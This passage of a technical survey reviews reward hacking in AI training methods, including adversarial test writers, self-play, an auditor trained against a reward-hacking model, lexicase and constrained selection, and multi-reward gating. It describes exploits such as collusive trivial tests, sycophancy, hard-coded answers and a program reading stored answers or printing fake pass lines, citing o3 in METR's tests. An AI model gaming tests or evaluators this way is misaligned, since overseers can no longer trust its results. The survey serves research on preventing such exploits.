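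The reward for a new test depends on how well the test separates correct programs from incorrect ones. If all the correct programs pass it, the reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it. If even one correct program fails it, the reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass it. Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct and 10 are not. The table compares this reward with a simpler one, which is 1 if all the correct programs pass the test and 0 otherwise.

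| New test | Correct programs that pass | Incorrect programs that pass | Simple reward | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Demanding | 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong, with an answer no program gives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, with an answer some incorrect programs give | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The simple reward gives the trivial test the maximum score. Trivial tests are also easier to write correctly than demanding ones, so a model trained on that reward comes to write more of them. The demanding test scores higher under CURE's reward, and a test that expects 2 + 2 to be 5 no longer gets the highest score by failing every program.

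The rule comes from an analysis of choosing a program by the number of generated tests it passes. Let p_u be the chance that a generated test is right, p₀₁ the chance that an incorrect program passes a right test, and p₀₀ the chance that it passes a wrong one. The analysis assumes that correct programs pass every right test and fail every wrong one. The quantity to maximise is then

μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

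which is the difference between how often a correct and an incorrect program pass a generated test. If μ is above zero, adding more tests eventually makes the correct program win almost every time. In a trial with a model of 14 billion parameters, the simple reward left p₀₁ at 42.2 per cent and p₀₀ at 14.7 per cent, while CURE's reward brought them down to 36.5 and 9.1 per cent. Incorrect programs thus still passed more than a third of the right tests.

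In CURE, only the ground-truth tests determine a program's reward and whether it counts as correct. A program therefore gains nothing by exploiting a generated test. But if it exploits a gap in the ground-truth tests, CURE treats it as correct. A new test that exposes the exploit then fails a "correct" program and can't earn a positive reward. The CURE researchers stress that their method needs no ground-truth code, but the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that it still relies on reference supervision.

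Two models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family were trained with CURE on 4,500 programming problems. Averaged over five benchmarks, the accuracy of the models' tests rose by 37.8 percentage points and the accuracy of their programs by 5.3. When the models wrote 16 programs and used 16 of their own tests to choose one, the accuracy of the chosen programs rose by 9.0 points. In a separate experiment, a model trained with CURE wrote the tests that rewarded another model's programs, and the gains were close to those from ground-truth tests. These results measure accuracy and don't include a count of exploits.

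### Separate models for code and tests

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, which trains one model to write unit tests and a separate model to write programs. Each problem comes with a reference solution instead of ground-truth tests, and a generated test is valid if the reference solution passes it. The test writer's main reward is the share of the other model's programs that fail at least one valid test. If three of its five tests are valid, and four of six programs fail at least one of those three, this reward is 4/6.

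A second reward is for validity:

R_valid = (number of valid tests) / max(number of tests, τ)

Without the minimum τ, a test writer could get full marks by writing a single trivial test. Lee and colleagues used τ to close this exploit in advance. If τ is 10, that test earns only 0.1. They train the test writer for a period, then train the code writer to pass as many of the valid generated tests as possible, and then return to the test writer.

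Here, unlike in CURE, generated tests determine the programs' rewards. The resulting code writer solved 15.3 per cent of 945 competition problems, compared with 15.9 per cent for the same model trained on the benchmark's own tests and under 12 per cent for one trained on tests by GPT-4o. The test writer's main reward levelled off at 0.626 in the first round, fell to 0.375 once the code writer had trained, and recovered to 0.447 in the second round. A third round brought no notable improvement. The tests had stopped getting better, but not because of disengagement, since neither side had won every contest. Lee and colleagues expect a larger test writer to keep improving for more rounds.

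*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also uses two models and a reference solution, but shows the test writer the program its tests are meant to break. The code writer produces eight programs for each problem, and the test writer produces eight suites of five tests for each program. If a test's expected answer is wrong, the system replaces it with the reference solution's answer and keeps the test, but lowers the test writer's validity score. Half of the test writer's reward is for validity and half is for making programs fail.

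One programming problem in the paper shows how the test writer benefits from seeing the code. The task was to find every set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target, without repeating a set. One program passed all the human-written tests even though it could return the same set twice. After training, the test writer produced lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which expose this fault. When the researchers hid the programs from the test writer, the code writer's average score on three benchmarks fell from 56.95 to 55.00 per cent.

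Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that programs have failed. Half of a program's reward comes from passing the book's tests for its problem. The book resembles the hall of fame in evolutionary work, except that the system deletes a test once programs have passed it often enough. This keeps the book small, but a fault that returns later may go unnoticed until the test writer finds it again.

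The table gives average benchmark scores for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. In the self-play version, one model wrote both the programs and the tests, and it wrote the tests without seeing the programs.

| Parameters | Before training | Human-written tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

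Code-A1 came first at every size, but it never led human-written tests by much more than one point. The result matters more for problems with a reference solution but few good tests, because it reduces the need to write tests by hand.

Weighting validity and difficulty equally also mattered. The test writer converged on trivial tests when all the weight was on validity, much as CURE's analysis would predict. When all the weight was on difficulty, training became unstable and test quality fell sharply.

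### When one model writes both

Code-A1 uses separate models for programs and tests to prevent collusion. If one model writes both, and sees its own program while writing the tests, it could write trivial tests that its program would pass. The reward for passing would offset the penalty for weak testing. Self-play systems can prevent this by hiding the program, but then the model writes only generic tests.

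How dangerous this is depends on how the trainers assign rewards. If an agent writes a program and its tests in one session and every token gets the same advantage, a trivial test that lets a bad program pass is rewarded along with the program. If each test is rewarded separately for distinguishing good programs from bad, as in CURE, a trivial test earns nothing, even though the same model wrote the program. Code-A1 gives a reason to expect collusion but does not measure it, because its experiments left out the feared setup, in which one model sees its own programs.

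A model that misreads a problem may also write a wrong program and a wrong test that expects the program's answer. CURE's p₀₀ includes both these cases and accidental agreement. Using two models does not necessarily prevent this, since the two in Code-A1 start as copies of the same model and the two in UTRL are both Qwen3-4B. Both systems use a reference solution to catch the shared mistake.

### Models that set problems for each other

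Self-play can also generate the problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model to propose programming tasks and solve them. A code executor checks that each proposed task works and computes the correct answer, as *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains. The model therefore can't simply declare a wrong answer right, though it can still propose useless tasks.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without an executor. Two copies of a model take the roles of Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the official answer, whether or not it is true. If p is the share of the Solver's answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

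r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the answers match. The system then keeps questions with between three and seven matching answers and trains the Solver to give the official ones.

A 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 per cent over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier. The questions became harder, but the official answers became less reliable. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, 79 per cent of the official answers were right in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. In the third round, the Solver was therefore earning reward for wrong answers on more than a third of the questions. These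 errors may have contributed to the decline in the fourth round, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The Challenger's reward has a related weakness, because p measures agreement rather than correctness. An ambiguous question with two readings gets the maximum reward if the Solver's answers split evenly between them. The filter removes questions whose answers scatter widely, but it keeps this one.

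Huang and colleagues thought R-Zero could not handle tasks without a definite answer, because there is no objective way to mark them. Newer systems extend self-play to such tasks. *G-Zero* (2026) applies it to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge alongside the challenger and solver. The judge marks the answers, but the solver may learn to exploit it, as it could any other reward model.

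### The same curve in evolutionary work

R-Zero's reward closely resembles the one Cartlidge and Bullock gave to test-setters that sometimes lose. When their virulence setting λ is 0.5, a test-setter with relative win rate x scores 4x(1 − x).

| p or x | R-Zero's reward | 4x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If p and x are the same number, the two formulas put questions in the same order. They would therefore be interchangeable under tournament selection but would differ somewhat under GRPO, which also uses the sizes of the rewards. 4x(1 − x) is also four times the variance of a set of right-or-wrong marks. By Bay and Yearick's result, GRPO makes its largest update when the marks are evenly split, so the questions that give the Challenger the highest reward also change the Solver most.

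However, p and x measure different things. x is a test-setter's win rate divided by the best test-setter's, so one that wins 10 per cent of its contests scores 1 if the best wins 20 per cent. R-Zero doesn't adjust p in this way, and a question on which one answer in ten disagrees with the majority earns 0.2. The evolutionary score also comes from contests against many different solutions, and the result of each contest is certain, whereas R-Zero relies on a majority vote among ten answers from one model. Designers can raise λ to favour harder tests, but R-Zero's score always peaks when p is one half.

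*Absolute Zero* is similar only in its general structure. Its proposer earns reward for tasks the solver can learn from, and the solver learns little from tasks that are far too easy or impossible. In UTRL and Code-A1, by contrast, making more programs fail always increases the test writers' reward, as it does for ordinary test-setters when λ is 1.

R-Zero, UTRL and Code-A1 cite neither Hillis nor Cartlidge and Bullock. R-Zero does cite recent work on filtering training problems by difficulty, so its use of the same curve probably comes from that work instead.

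### Training an auditor against a hacker

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model trained on human preferences. Meanwhile, a small network called the Auditor learns to recognise responses that scored well by exploiting the reward model. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input instead of the text, and the Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit.

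The Auditor needs examples of both genuine responses and exploits. Responses that people preferred serve as the genuine examples. For exploits, the system looks for Hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response but whose activations differ from the rejected response's in a different direction than the preferred response's activations do. A high score reached this way suggests that the reward model is responding to something other than what people liked.

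In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new model on the gated reward

R_gated = R × A^γ

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets the severity. On a set of high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine ones 0.91 on average and exploits 0.89. The Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, a response with A at 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps about 4 per cent. The genuine responses came from the same pool as the Auditor's training examples, so this comparison may flatter it.

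The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. PPO is an older policy gradient method. Sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means hard-coding answers or tampering with tests.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO after retraining the reward model on the Hacker's output | PPO with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
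| Response length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Success on held-out coding tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor prevented most of the exploitation, though gaming was still nearly five times as common as before training. It also worked better than retraining the reward model, which agrees with Baldo and colleagues' finding that a retrained reward model develops new weaknesses. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect excessive length fairly well, and one trained on excessive length could detect sycophancy fairly well, but both were only slightly better than chance at detecting gamed code. Designers therefore still need examples of exploits roughly similar to the ones they want to detect.

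Beigi and colleagues anticipated disengagement, though they don't use the term. If the Auditor improves too fast, the Hacker gets no useful guidance, so after a warm-up the system updates the Auditor only when the Hacker has been evading it. Cartlidge and Bullock dealt with the same problem by changing the stronger side's reward instead. The Auditor also keeps training on exploits it once missed, which guards against cycling. But it can no longer adapt after the second stage begins, so a long enough run might turn up exploits that the Hacker never tried.

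### Evolving models and tasks

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Hillis's original design because it evolves a population of language models without policy gradients. Its system, AC/DC, makes new models by merging the parameters of two parent models and adding noise. A large fixed model, called the scientist, writes tasks with answers and scoring programs. It makes a task harder if most of the models solve it and easier if few do, so a task is not rewarded when models fail it.

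Two filters set minimum standards. One discards models that write gibberish, and the other replaces tasks that no model can solve with the tasks they were derived from. The second filter therefore removes tasks on which the scientist's side would always win. Dai and colleagues took the idea of minimum standards from evolutionary work by Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley, which they cite.

Coverage is the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Across four model families, groups of eight evolved models covered 10.2 percentage points more than one much larger model from the same family, but the groups had eight attempts at each question and the large model had one. The gain was 2.0 points over eight attempts by one ordinary model. When the system had to choose one answer from the group, it scored 0.25 points below the large model. In a separate comparison,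 evolving the tasks as well as the models raised coverage by 3.6 points over evolving the models on a fixed set of synthetic tasks.

The scientist is the weak point of this design because it writes both the questions and the answers. Three expert reviewers examined 47 of its tasks and judged 97.8 per cent correct. That is much higher than the accuracy of R-Zero's majority vote, though the two were measured on different kinds of question.

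### Evidence about exploits

| System | What decides the right answer | Stalling or collusion | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | Ground-truth tests | Stable training reported | Accuracy of programs and tests |
| UTRL | Reference solution | Tests stopped improving in the third round | Accuracy, quality of tests |
| Code-A1 | Reference solution | Designed to prevent collusion, which it did not test for | Accuracy, quality of tests |
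| R-Zero | Majority vote | Scores fell after one to three rounds | Accuracy, errors in the official answers |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | Human preferences and task measures | Update rules to stop either side winning | Rates of exploitation, task performance |
| AC/DC | The scientist model's answers | Filter for impossible tasks | Coverage, human review of tasks |

Benchmark scores give some indirect evidence about exploits. UTRL's code writer did not do much worse on the benchmark's own tests than the model trained on those tests, as it would have if it had mostly learned to fool the generated tests. But a rising score can't rule out exploits, because in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, ordinary PPO raised both success on held-out coding tests and the rate of gaming.

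Better tests also don't isolate the evaluator from the program being tested. The script that Code-A1 uses in training runs the reference solution, stores the right answers in a variable, and then runs the candidate program in the same Python process. The script reads the test results from that process's printed output. A candidate program could therefore look up the stored answers, as o3 did in METR's tests, or print lines saying that it passed. The small models in this experiment may never have tried either, but a more capable model trained with the same script could get full marks without solving the problem, however good the generated tests were.

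## Several objectives and hard limits in place of one score

Most programs that train models or evolve candidates add test results and any scores for speed, length or safety into one number. A large enough gain on one criterion can then make up for complete failure on another, however good the tests are. Many evolutionary researchers therefore compare candidates on each criterion separately, or turn some criteria into limits that a high score elsewhere can't offset.

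Suppose a designer wants a faster version of a program that still passes its ten tests, and scores each candidate by adding the number of tests it passes to its speed-up.

| Candidate | Tests passed | Speed-up | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged program | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Faster, with two faults | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Slightly faster, with three faults | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Exits at once | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The empty program wins easily. Multiplying the speed-up by 0.3 prevents this only if the empty program's speed-up is small enough. With a speed-up of 30, it scores 9 and loses to the unchanged program, which scores 10.3, but a speed-up of 100 would give it a score of 30 and it would win again. A safe weight therefore depends on the most extreme value the search can reach, which the designer seldom knows in advance.

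### Pareto dominance

Pareto selection applies the rule behind Pareto co-evolution to criteria instead of opponents. It discards any candidate that another dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In the table, the program with two faults dominates the one with three because it passes more tests and runs faster. None of the other three dominates another.

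The empty program survives because nothing else is as fast, but it no longer displaces the working programs. The designer also sees that it passed zero tests, which a sum of 30 would have hidden.

Pareto selection becomes less useful as criteria are added, because almost every candidate is then best at some combination of them. If 1,000 candidates have independent random values on two criteria, only seven or eight on average are undominated, meaning that no other candidate beats them on both. With ten criteria, more than half are undominated, so selection can eliminate fewer than half of the candidates.

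Splitting one objective into several, called multi-objectivisation, can also help a search escape a local optimum. Suppose the two halves of a delivery route are 5 km each, and a change makes them 3 km and 8 km. A search that minimises only the total rejects the change, because it lengthens the route from 10 km to 11 km. If each half is a separate objective, neither route dominates the other, so the search keeps both and may later shorten the second half of the new one. In experiments on small route-planning problems, the technique helped in some cases. It addresses deception but does not correct a faulty measure of distance.

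### Hard limits and how strictly to enforce them

The designer in the example could require at least eight passed tests. Evolutionary algorithms traditionally enforce such a limit by subtracting a penalty for each violation, so the designer again has to choose a weight. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, tested different penalty weights on a standard engineering problem, the design of a welded beam with four dimensions and five constraints. With a small weight, 13 of 50 runs never found a design that met the constraints. With larger weights every run found one, but most settled on it too early, and even the best results were mostly over 50 per cent worse than the best known design.

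Deb removed the weight by using tournament selection, which only has to decide which of two candidates is better. Three rules settle every case:

- A candidate that meets all the limits beats one that doesn't.
- If both meet the limits, the one with the better objective wins.
- If neither does, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

The rules never trade the objective against a violation, so no speed-up could make up for the empty program's violation. It would also rank below the program with three faults, because that program misses the limit by only one test. On nine test problems, including the beam, the method repeatedly came closer to the true optimum than earlier results had.

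However, a search can get trapped if it always prefers candidates that meet the limits. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, point out that acceptable solutions may lie in separate regions, and a search may have to pass through unacceptable ones to move between them. Their method sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours in the ranking. If both neighbours meet the limits, the one with the better objective value ranks higher. Otherwise, the algorithm compares them by objective value with probability P and by how much they violate the limits with probability 1 − P.

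They set P, the probability of comparing two candidates by objective alone, at 0.45. A candidate that breaks a limit but has a better objective than its acceptable neighbour wins a single comparison 45 per cent of the time. It wins most of nine such comparisons about 38 per cent of the time, and most of 99 only about 16 per cent of the time. The ranking still favours acceptable candidates, but a few rule-breakers survive and can lead the search to better acceptable ones. On 13 benchmark functions, with 30 runs each, this ranking gave better results than the latest published method on all but one. When P rose above one half, the search had great difficulty finding any acceptable solutions.

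The two methods suit different limits. Stochastic ranking makes sense when breaking a limit during the search is harmless, as with a simulated beam. It is a poor choice when a violation means that an agent has deleted a user's files, because the search would still breed from that agent 45 per cent of the time.

### Penalties on program size

Evolved programs tend to accumulate useless code, called bloat, so many fitness functions subtract a penalty for length. Size can instead be a separate objective, or be used only to choose between otherwise good programs. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) describes double lexicase selection, which favours compact programs by repeating a selection step ten times for each choice.

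Size limits give some protection against memorised answers, because a table of a thousand stored outputs is longer than a short general rule. But they only help when the exploit is longer than the genuine solution. Most of GenProg's plausible patches had the effect of deleting code, so a size penalty would have favoured them. It would also have favoured the lookup-table compiler in *SpecBench* over the real one, which was more than twice as long.

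### Lexicase selection

Each test is a separate criterion, and adding up the results hides which tests a program passed. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, uses the individual results instead. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes the procedure. For each parent, the algorithm starts with the whole population and puts the test cases in a new random order. It goes through the cases one at a time, removing every program that fails, until one program is left. If all the remaining programs fail a case, the standard version keeps them all and moves to the next case. If several programs remain after the last case, the algorithm picks one at random.

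Suppose program A passes cases 1, 2 and 3, and program B passes only case 4. A beats B whenever the two are compared by total score. Under lexicase selection, B beats A whenever case 4 comes first, which happens in a quarter of the shuffles. B may contain the only code in the population that handles case 4, and selecting B allows recombination to join that code to A's.

Spector, Ding and Boldi (2023), in *Particularity*, call programs like B specialists and describe them as often "atrociously bad" on other cases. They also explain why dividing the credit for each case among the programs that pass it doesn't have the same effect as lexicase. If ten programs pass only the first of two cases, ten pass only the second, and one passes both, each case's point is divided among 11 programs, so the program that passes both gets 2/11. If the chance of reproducing is proportional to credit, that program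 produces about 9 per cent of the offspring. Under lexicase it wins every time, because each case removes the ten rivals that fail it, whichever case comes first. This difference suggests one reason why Cartlidge and Bullock's populations split into specialists under resource sharing in the matching game.

Lexicase has a good record at evolving programs. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) cites benchmark studies by Helmuth and Spector and by Helmuth and Abdelhady in which it outperformed tournament selection and other methods on two suites of programming problems. Later work improved it by testing each generation on only a small sample of the cases, which allows more generations with the same amount of computation and makes memorisation harder. An "informed" version picks cases that different groups of programs pass, so that the sample contains fewer duplicates. The table shows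 how many runs out of 100, as reported by Spector and colleagues, produced a program that also passed the held-out tests. The sampled versions used 5 per cent of the cases, and every ten generations the informed one re-estimated which cases differ.

| Problem | All cases | Random sample | Informed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 24 | 25 | 100 |
| Find Pair | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Fizz Buzz | 13 | 64 | 94 |
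| Fuel Cost | 41 | 72 | 85 |
| Greatest common divisor | 20 | 74 | 67 |
| Grade | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scrabble Score | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Small or Large | 34 | 93 | 69 |

Sampling helped on most problems, but the informed version did worse than random sampling on two of the eight. Population size also affects whether specialists are selected. A specialist that wins only when one particular case out of 100 comes first has a 1 per cent chance at each selection. An algorithm that selects 50 parents per generation therefore misses that specialist about 60 per cent of the time, while one that selects 1,000 almost never does.

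Lexicase selection is only a partial defence against exploits. It stops a trick that earns many easy points from crowding out everything else. But if program B passed case 4 only because it contained the stored answer, lexicase would still give it the same quarter of the selections. The held-out tests in these benchmarks distinguish general programs from those that rely on stored answers.

### The KL penalty as a soft limit

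A policy gradient method needs one number for each answer, so people who train language models usually add up their criteria before the update. The term they most often add is the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that GRPO originally included this penalty to prevent reward hacking, but that some recent training runs leave it out.

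A simple calculation shows how it works. Suppose an exploit earns 1, other answers earn 0, and the original model uses the exploit with probability q. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the best probability p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × e^(1/β)

With q at 1 per cent, the exploit ends up in 99.6 per cent of answers when β is 0.1, 22 per cent when β is 0.3, and less than 3 per cent when β is 1. However, a correct answer that earns the same reward gets the same multiplier. If the original model wrote four correct answers for every exploit, the optimum keeps that ratio whatever β is. The penalty therefore holds back learning as well as cheating. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), it limits how much the model changes but not in which direction.

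*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found a case in which a KL penalty did harm. Training without the penalty made exploits rarer among the answers the verifier accepted. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. A KL penalty helps only if the original model's mixture of honest answers and exploits is better than the one training would reach without it.

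Smaller penalties may have little effect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 while training Llama 3.1 8B against a judge that scored answers without reasoning first. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every weight and with no penalty. The penalty also made little difference in the loophole experiments by Liu, Mou and colleagues.

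### Weights that adjust themselves

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces a fixed weight with one that rises while the model is breaking a limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual form. If J_R is the average reward, J_C the average amount of some unwanted behaviour and d the limit on it, training looks for the model that maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and raises the multiplier λ whenever J_C exceeds d. When J_C falls below d, λ shrinks, but never below zero.

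Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied this to training on human preferences. They combined several reward models, each measuring a different quality. Each model's score tracks real quality only up to some point, beyond which raising it makes the answers worse. Their method treats that point as a limit, and the multipliers become the reward models' weights. They also found that these points shift when the reward models' scores are correlated, so testing each model alone could give the wrong limits.

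Someone still has to find the points at which to set the limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes finding them by training a model with no KL penalty and plotting its reward against the scores of a better evaluator. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a way to search for them during a single run. With either method, an inaccurate evaluator can put the limits in the wrong place.

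These limits are also weaker than Deb's in one respect, because they apply to an average, J_C, while Deb's rules apply to every candidate. If the limit on test tampering is 5 per cent, a model that tampers in one answer out of 20 satisfies it.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports that GRPO can stop the penalty multiplier from working, based on experiments with models that answer questions about images. GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by dividing its reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are harmful and the rest of the reward is the same for all. The harmful answers have an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58. Making the penalty five times larger multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation by five, so the advantages stay the same. In the experiment, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without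 changing the model's behaviour, and the rate of harmful answers was 10.2 per cent, against 8.9 per cent in the comparison.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO's division by the standard deviation also lets one reward dominate another. When rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are about 0.2 and 0.98, and the model learns almost entirely from the second reward.

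In one experiment, researchers trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs, a simple English sentence, scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

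Ichihara and colleagues instead calculate a separate advantage for each reward and add the advantages together, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence. On the test set, the Llama model scored 0.90 for readability when trained with GRPO and 0.69 when trained with separate advantages. But a judge not used in training preferred the GRPO model to the original only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained with separate advantages.

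*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same method, but for a different reason, and then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and the first answer gets neither reward. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second answer gets one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately changes these to −1.41 and +1.41 when the second answer gets both, so the model learns more from an answer that does both things well.

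Equal influence is the wrong aim, however, if one reward matters more and the other is easier to get. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show this with a correctness reward and a second reward for something easy, such as brevity. In a group of eight answers, for example, one might be correct but long, four short but wrong, and three neither correct nor short. If the rewards are added, five answers score 1, and GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +0.77. Four of those five are short and wrong, so training mostly reinforces short, wrong answers. These become more common in the next group, which strengthens the effect. In a simplified model of training, Li and colleagues prove that any rule that treats the two rewards alike eventually leads to the easy behaviour, even if the model starts out preferring the correct one.

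Lowering the weight of the easy reward may only delay this. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, the short ones get the same advantage whether the reward for being short is 0.1 or 1.

### Rewards that depend on correctness

The remedy in *Multi-Reward Hacking* is a gate, which pays the second reward only to correct answers. If R_P is 1 for a correct answer and R_A is 1 for a short one, the reward is

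R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, a correct short answer scores 1, a correct long one scores 0.5, and a wrong one scores 0 regardless of length. In the group of eight, only the correct answer would now have a positive advantage. This works much like Deb's first two rules, with correctness as the limit and brevity as the objective. Deb's third rule has no counterpart, because all wrong answers score the same.

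The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. The second reward was for answers under 200 tokens in one setting and for negative final answers in the other. Rewarding negative answers imitates a faulty grader, since only about 5 per cent of the true answers were negative. "Solved" means that at least one of four attempts was correct.

| How training combined the rewards | Solved, brevity reward | Mean length in tokens | Solved, negative-answer reward | Negative answers |
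|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
| Added equally | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| Adjustable multiplier | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% | 91.9% |
| Normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% | 100% |
| Gated on correctness | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

Nine tokens is just enough for a guess without any reasoning. In the negative-answer setting, the weighted sum produced 99.9 per cent negative answers with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, although the same weights looked safe with the larger one. Taking the lower of the two rewards also fails, because a correct long solution earns nothing while a lucky guess earns full marks, so the model has no incentive to keep reasoning.

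Programming showed the same pattern. Qwen3-1.7B earned a second reward for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. When the two rewards were added together, 98 per cent of its programs exited immediately and it solved no problems. With the gate, 31 per cent exited immediately, about the same as when only correctness was rewarded, and the model solved 33.5 per cent of the problems.

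These are the clearest figures on exploits for any of the multi-reward methods, but the researchers designed the second rewards to be tempting. A milder target does less damage. Liu, Dong and colleagues set a limit of 4,000 tokens, which still lets a model reason at length, and tested both remedies on DeepSeek-R1-7B. The table gives the model's results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Length reward paid to | Method | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
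|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Correct short answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Correct short answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Here separate normalisation helped, and combining it with the gate gave the best accuracy. The two experiments are compatible if separate normalisation works for rewards that a model can satisfy together fairly easily, and a gate is necessary when the easy reward conflicts strongly with the important one.

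A gate requires someone to decide which reward to trust. Li and colleagues propose briefly training a copy of the model on each reward alone and trusting the reward that changes the model least, as measured by KL divergence per token. On mathematics, the easy rewards changed the Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as much as correctness did, and the procedure chose correctness in every setting. They acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a reward is right. A reward the model could already exploit might change it very little.

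### Lexicase selection with gradients

None of these methods keeps individual test cases separate as lexicase does. GRPO keeps problems separate to some extent, because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, and a rare success on a hard problem gets a large advantage. But the test results for each problem are usually combined into a single pass-or-fail result or a percentage.

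Ding and Spector (2023) combine lexicase selection with gradient training in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Gradient Lexicase Selection*. They make four copies of a network, divide the training images into four random parts and train each copy on a different part. Lexicase then goes through the training images in random order, removing each copy that misclassifies the current image, until one is left. If all the remaining copies get an image wrong, it picks one of them at random, which saves time early in training. They then make four copies of the selected network and repeat the cycle.

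The method improved accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations of network and dataset, by at most 0.68 percentage points. MobileNetV2, a network designed to be very small, got slightly worse on two of the three datasets. On one dataset, Ding and Spector also replaced lexicase with tournament selection and kept everything else the same. Lexicase did better with all seven networks, by 0.06 to 0.45 points, so the selection method accounted for part of the gain.

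The experiments used image classifiers with fixed labels and no evaluator to tamper with, so they tested generalisation, not resistance to exploits. The method also selects between whole networks only after gradient descent has trained them. Each copy still learns from an average over its own images, and if a language model were trained this way, all four copies could learn an exploit before selection took place.

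### Exploits that satisfy every criterion

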